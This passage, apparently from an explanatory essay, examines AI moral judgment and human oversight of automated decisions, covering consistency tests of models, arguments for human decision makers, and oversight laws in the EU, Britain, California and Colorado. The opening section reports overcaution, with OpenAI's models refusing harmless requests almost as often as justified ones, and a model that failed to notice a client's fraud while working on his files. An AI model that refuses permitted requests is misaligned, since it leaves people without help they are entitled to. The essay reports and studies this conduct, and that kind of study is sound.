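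Lazar proposes testing whether a model's answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within the range a society accepts, instead of whether it matches a correct answer. He also wants a model's judgments to be consistent across cases. His group tested this with sets of seven statements, each describing more of some good or bad thing than the last. For example, as the number of people a model could save rises from 10 to 100, it should become no less likely to choose saving them over a fixed alternative. The best models followed the expected pattern about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10% for a model without chatbot training. The remaining failures matter because a model can argue for each choice separately, and a reader can't tell from any single argument that the choices conflict.

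Lazar's group also asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused these requests almost as often as requests they were justified in refusing. Grok helped with both kinds. Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart, though they too refused some harmless requests. A model like OpenAI's would be unhelpful to someone who had received a wrong Robodebt demand.

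Almost all these tests use short written cases, in which the writer has already picked out most of what matters. Lazar accepts this limit, and adds that knowing the right action is different from taking it. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise Marcus's fraud, but did not always do so while working on his files. Anyone planning to delegate a moral decision to a model should therefore test it on the actual job, including with users who want it to behave badly.

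### What people say they want

People can respect a model's advice without wanting it to decide. Dinerstein's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* summarises a 2018 set of surveys by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who also worked on the study of *The Ethicist*. Each survey had about 240 participants, who read about moral decisions in driving, parole, medicine and war. They preferred a human decision maker to a machine, even after learning that the decision had turned out well.

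The preference had limits, since participants chose an expert machine over an inexpert person. More accepted a machine that only advised a doctor, though at least a third still wanted the doctor to decide alone. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the survey did not ask about blame. Köbis and colleagues found a similar reluctance in people who had just delegated a task. Of these, 74% would rather do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

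People may have this preference only because the systems are unfamiliar, and may lose it as they use them more. Three arguments are meant to show that the preference has a better basis, which would hold even if the machine chose well.

### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some choices need a person because the facts and values involved do not settle them. Suppose someone is torn between a career in law and one in graphic design. If the two were equally good, an extra $500 a year in law would make law better. Often it doesn't, and the person remains just as torn. Chang calls such options "on a par" in *Human in the Loop!*, meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal.

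A program that gives every option a single score, *U*, has no way to represent this. Either one score is higher or the two are equal, and if they are equal, then

*U*(law + $500) > *U*(design)

The program would therefore recommend law as soon as someone added the $500. According to Chang, people may flip a coin if they are uncertain which option is better or cannot compare the options at all, but not if the options are on a par. In her wider work, she argues that people should then commit to one option, and that this commitment gives them a reason they did not have before. By choosing law, the person becomes someone for whom law is the right career. A machine cannot make that commitment for them. Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person to settle them. She does not want to ban machines from deciding, and considers such a ban unrealistic.

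One reply is that parity may not exist. Some philosophers think "better" is just vague in these cases, and Chang herself allows an arbitrary choice when vagueness is the only obstacle. The argument is also much weaker when someone decides for another person. If two patients have equally strong but very different claims to one kidney, a surgeon's personal commitment to one of them is no comfort to the other, who might reasonably prefer a lottery. Chang's argument is strongest for choices about one's own life, such as whether to have an operation. It also gives a health service some reason to set its own priorities, but the service would set them in a policy covering many patients, not separately for each kidney.

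### Someone to answer for the decision

Another argument, based on what people owe to those they harm, is that only a moral agent should make a decision that someone may have to answer for. A doctor who makes a serious mistake should be able to explain it, accept blame and feel sorry. A model can write an apology, but it loses nothing by apologising. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

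The reply is that the people who delegated the decision can answer for it, as a hospital answers for a faulty scanner. If nobody could fairly answer for it, there would be a responsibility gap, but that would be a reason to improve how decisions are delegated rather than to keep every decision with a person.

Köbis's results complicate this reply, because the people who should answer for a machine's lies can set a vague goal and then say they never asked it to lie. A record of their instructions would help, and delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than speaking privately to an employee. Designers could also show users what a setting will do before they confirm it. A participant who saw "your four will become a six" beside the dial would have found it harder to deny asking for a lie.

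Moral agents are also useful before a decision is carried out, because they can refuse to do it, as the human agents did in the dice game. GPT-5.2's refusals in the basement scenario suggest that a machine without moral agency can sometimes provide the same protection, so the case for a human agent here depends on whether the human refuses more reliably than the machine.

### Dignity

The third argument, from Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), is that someone facing life in prison or the refusal of a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for a human life. This argument does not depend on mistakes or blame. Susienka holds that giving the decision to a machine denies them that recognition, even if every expert agrees with the result. It also diminishes the judge or doctor, who gives up part of a responsibility people have for one another.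 Susienka limits the argument to serious decisions within relationships that carry special duties, such as those between doctors and patients. For some of these decisions, Susienka wants people to have a right to a human decision, and wants the public to debate the scope of that right.

This explains what may be missing when a machine decides well, but human decisions can lack it too. The bail judges who decided from a written report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes, can hardly have given much thought to each defendant's life. A careful official who explained a machine's decision and listened to the person's objections might show more respect, although Susienka would say that this official had not borne the weight of deciding.

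A human decision can also harm other people. Suppose a program would wrongly jail 50 out of 1,000 defendants and a judge would wrongly jail 70. If the judge decides every case, 20 more people are wrongly jailed so that all 1,000 can have a human decision. Those 20 might not feel respected. One way to reduce the conflict is to let each defendant choose between the judge and the program, since dignity presumably includes having some say in how others treat you. But the defendants would need to know both error rates, and the judge would still have to spend more than five minutes on each person who chose a human decision.

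## Laws that require a human to decide

The European Union already has a limited form of the right to a human decision that Susienka wants. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing".

The right covers only decisions that have a legal effect on someone or affect them to a similar degree. Cancelling a person's benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of decisions with a similar effect are a computer's rejection of an online credit application or a job application without human involvement. The right normally doesn't cover a program's choice of which advertisement to show someone.

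Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company's rejections still count as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" on each one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, the right is often to have a human review a decision the machine has already made.

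### When a score is already a decision

A German lender refused someone a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score worked.

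The court recognised that a credit agency can have much of the power to decide, in Moor's sense, without signing anything. But it did not define "strongly". The bail judges Angelova studied usually followed the program when it recommended release, so they would presumably have drawn strongly on it by the GDPR's test. They overruled about half of its recommendations to detain, so it is hard to say whether they drew strongly on those.

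In February 2025, the same court ruled on a second case, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automatic credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

### Uber's reviewers

Uber ended several drivers' access to its app because it suspected them of fraud. The drivers, most of whom worked in Britain, sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that staff in Kraków investigated each case and all had to agree before dismissing anyone. A district court accepted this in 2021.

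In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human review of its dismissals was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The court therefore treated the dismissals as solely automated, although Uber said that more than one person had approved each one.

Uber lost because it had to show that the reviewers had really reviewed the decisions, and it could not. The court did not establish that they were careless. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on Uber, because a dismissed driver has no way of finding out what happened in an office in Kraków.

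### Britain loosens the rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced most of it on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, have a human intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity.

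The new law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A British employer could now reject job applicants by computer without asking for their consent, as long as it offered them these safeguards.

There is a decent argument for letting companies automate decisions openly. They would have less reason to hire people to click "confirm", and an automated decision with a good appeal process may be better than a sham human review. But the protection then depends on people complaining. Robodebt's victims could complain, but the department corrected their debts one at a time and kept using the same method.

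Parliament's human rights committee wants stricter rules. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form their own view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

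In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It says responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The government does not have to follow these recommendations.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

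The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead tells the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
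- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts. Military systems are exempt. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it.

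These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Much of the list is good engineering practice. The item on automation bias is the least convincing, because awareness of the bias may not help much. A maker could satisfy this item with a warning in the manual, but the students in Skitka's flight experiment followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could fail.

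For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check helps only if the second person doesn't simply trust the first. If each person notices a false match half the time, two people judging independently will both miss it only a quarter of the time. If the second simply trusts the first, they will both miss it half the time, as often as one person checking alone.

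### California: corroborate before dismissing

California's SB 947 applies human review to discipline and dismissal. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. While the bill awaited his signature, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, described it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

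Under the final text of *SB 947*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If that person cannot corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

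If a case reaches a court or the state's Labor Commissioner and the evidence shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. As in the Uber case, the burden of proof falls on the side that has the records. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though courts can also award damages.

The law is weak on corroboration because the reviewer may use the data that went into the system as well as other evidence. Suppose a warehouse's software flags a packer as slow because a broken scanner recorded only half of her parcels. A reviewer who checks the flag against the scanner's log will find that they agree. Robodebt's averages would have passed the same check, because they followed from the tax data. The law also leaves "primarily" undefined and sets no minimum for the reviewer's time or training.

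It covers employees, so it probably does not help most of the state's ride-hailing drivers, whom California law treats as independent contractors.

### Colorado: a score that someone saw

Colorado's legislature replaced its AI law in May 2026, before the old one took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about things such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

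An employer could easily claim that a score had no such influence, because nobody can observe a manager's thoughts. The state's attorney general addressed this in rules adopted on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main one: the state presumes that a system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision.

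The rules include an example. A hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot. Useful evidence includes:

- an independent review of substantial information besides the output
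- enough time to carry it out
- the authority and expertise to do so
- a decision that went against the output

This is close to the legal idea of meaningful human involvement, but the employer now has to document it. The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but he offered no evidence of this kind.

If a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the candidate must receive an explanation within 30 days. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the explanation to be specific. For example, a landlord who charged a tenant a higher deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100, and the personal data behind it, since a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough.

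The candidate can also ask for a human review. The employer must finish it within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it. This ban keeps the reviewer from deferring to a second machine, but it also rules out a program that might point out a missing document. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules set out when employers can refuse a request for review.

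Businesses opposed parts of the October draft. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption should be narrower, to match the law's wording, and that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement of the law on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. After that, only the attorney general will be able to enforce it, and companies will have 60 days to fix a violation.

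California's separate privacy rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover a tool only when a business uses its output without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three conditions for such involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

In both states, real human review exempts a tool from at least some of the rules. This rewards careful employers, but in Colorado, a candidate whose application was carefully reviewed has no right under this law to learn about the tool's score. She has to trust that the review happened.

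The Colorado General Assembly also exempted tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A summary can influence a decision as much as a score can. If the summary omits that an applicant spent two years caring for a parent, the manager sees an unexplained gap in the applicant's work history and has no score to question.

### Green's objection

The American scholar Ben Green thinks that most such laws rest on the mistaken assumption that people can spot an algorithm's errors and override it when appropriate. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and found that this assumption was common. The experiments he reviewed suggested that people cannot reliably catch and correct such errors, whether officials leave them free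 to disagree with the algorithm or explicitly ask for meaningful input.

Green also objects that these policies do harm even when everyone follows them. An agency can answer criticism of a bad tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the official then takes the blame for the tool's mistakes. The promise of oversight makes it easier for the agency to adopt tools it could not otherwise defend.

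Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that using the algorithm for this decision is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Australia's Department of Human Services would have had trouble passing Green's test with Robodebt, while Amsterdam came much closer to his approach with Smart Check. His proposal is slow, and a bad process may continue while an agency gathers evidence about its replacement. An agency can also mislead whoever reviews its case, as happened with Robodebt. The test should apply to the existing human process too, since the bail judges who did worse than the program would not have passed it easily.

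Green's evidence is about how well people correct a machine. It does not show that people are useless in the process, because lawmakers may want them there for another reason.

### Nine jobs for a human

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind for the human they require. Most of the examples here come from cases already described.

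| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adjust to unusual circumstances | A radiologist checking a mammogram |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Uber's test driver |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision acceptable | A judge explaining a sentence |
| Dignitary | Make sure that someone treats those affected as people | An official who hears a claimant's objections |
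| Accountability | Answer for the result | The physician whose licence is on a Utah prescription |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has attended to them | An employee who signs off automatic rejections |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A user answering a coding agent's permission prompts |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a person | A driver whom a railway keeps on an automatic train |
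| Interface | Help people deal with the system | The contact person named in a California dismissal notice |

One person may not be able to do several of these jobs at once. Permission prompts slow a coding agent down, but answering hundreds of them makes people worse at catching mistakes. A physician can be accountable for a prescription she never saw, but she had no chance to correct it.

Each job a human reviewer does needs its own test. If the reviewer is there to correct errors, the organisation should measure whether decisions are better with the reviewer than without. If the reviewer is there to hear people out, a rule that guarantees each person a conversation would be more useful than that measurement. Article 22 of the GDPR seems intended to cover both jobs, since it provides for human intervention and for a chance to state one's view, but a person who uses either right might get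 only a single email from the company.

Lawmakers who skip this step fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They worry that an algorithm lacks judgement, so they add a human who has it and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. But the pair has problems of its own, such as automation bias and poor handovers. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system, as governments do with railways and nuclear reactors. For example, limits on how long a train crew may work deal with tiredness directly instead of telling the crew to stay alert.

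### Telling a veto from a conversation

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to make the differences exact. They treat a decision process as a program that stops at certain points to put a question to a person. A question is "real" only if the answer can change which results are still possible. In simplified notation, let *x* be the case, *m* the machine's calculation and *f* the person's answer. There are three main designs:

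- **Trivial monitoring.** The result is *m*(*x*), or nothing if the person stops the process.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine does its work and asks one real question, and the answer is the result, *f*(*m*(*x*)).
- **Involved interaction.** The machine asks more than one real question and uses the answers in further calculations, such as *f*(*m*₂(*f*(*m*₁(*x*)))), with no need for a fixed limit.

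In the first design, for example, a route planner offers one route to accept or reject. In the second, it offers several routes. In the third, driver and planner work out the trip together, from when to leave to how many stops to make. The second design could in theory imitate a fixed series of questions by listing a route for every combination of answers at the end. But 20 yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, which is too many for anyone to choose from sensibly.

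Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential to be safe and reliable, because it uses more of the person's judgement and each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But it also makes responsibility harder to assign. After 30 exchanges, it may be impossible to tell whose contribution led to a bad result, whereas it is obvious who gave a single answer at the end. They argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, and that EU and UK law doesn't account for the differences between the designs.

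By this classification, Uber's reviewers were trivial monitors, since they could only approve or block a dismissal. A veto may be enough here, because the driver keeps working if a reviewer blocks the dismissal. It is much less useful to a person applying for a benefit. She needs a different decision, and if the official can only stop the process, she gets nothing. So whether a law can require only a veto depends on what happens to the person when someone uses it.

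The classification describes what a reviewer could do, not what the reviewer does. An official may be free to enter any decision at all and still copy the machine's suggestion every time, so that *f*(*m*(*x*)) = *m*(*x*). Only records of past reviews can expose this. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and a competent reviewer catches half of its errors. The reviewer should then reject about 2.5% of its outputs. The chance of seeing no rejections in 100 cases is

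0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

so a clean run of 100 is only mildly suspicious. In 1,000 cases the chance is about one in 100 billion, and a reviewer who has never disagreed is almost certainly not doing the job.

Colorado is interested in decisions that went against the output for the same reason. But an employer could game this by occasionally hiring the second person on the list arbitrarily, and the bail judges' overrides show that frequent disagreement doesn't prove people are deciding well. A regulator would also need to know whether the disagreements were right.

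### A fixed list, or delegation that someone can undo

Some lawmakers avoid having to measure human review by naming decisions that a machine may not make. Since 1978, French law has barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny insured care as medically unnecessary. The AI Act bans predicting from profiling alone that a particular person will commit a crime.

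A list of decisions that a human must make is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on an official's skill at noticing errors. It suits decisions that nobody can reverse, such as launching a nuclear weapon, because an appeal afterwards is useless. But a list that names whole subjects is too crude. For example, "medical decisions" would include both a defibrillator's shock and the choice of whether to have surgery.

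Germany instead restricts automation according to the type of decision. Since 2017, its general law on administrative procedure has let an authority issue a fully automatic decision only if another law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. The second condition resembles Moor's clear standards. It would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because officials could present the debt calculations as arithmetic. The first condition might have stopped it, because the government would have had to ask parliament openly for permission to automate the debts.

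Even a well-drafted list controls only who makes the final decision. The SCHUFA case shows that this can make little difference when the person who signs nearly always follows a score.

Administrative lawyers are used to delegation, because no minister can personally make every decision issued in the minister's name. In *Carltona* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials may decide on a minister's behalf while the minister answers to Parliament. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argued that US agencies could likewise use machine learning within existing law if people set its goals and kept ultimate control. On this view, delegation is acceptable if the person affected gets reasons and an independent review, and if the institution can take the power back.

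Aziz Huq goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), where he doubts that people should have such a right in general and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. That would help defendants whom a judge would wrongly jail but a good program would not. However, it does not answer Susienka's argument from dignity.

Delegation of this kind also requires the institution to stand by what its machine does. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office then said that nobody had decided to waive anything. In 2018 the Federal Court agreed by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process, and no official had gone through one. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the legal meaning of "decision"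 had to adapt to automation. His view is better for the public, because otherwise an agency can choose which of its computer's letters to stand by.

The administrative approach works best when mistakes are easy to notice and correct, as with a wrong parking fine. It was poorly suited to Robodebt, because many people did not know that their debts were wrong, and a refund could not make up for years of fear.

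California's rule on insured care combines the two approaches by requiring a person only for refusals. If a program can safely approve 800 of 1,000 requests and passes the other 200 to physicians, they have five times as long for each case. The rule fits insurance because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs money. If Utah applied it to prescription renewals, physicians would review the wrong decisions, because the dangerous mistake there is approving a drug that the patient should have stopped taking.
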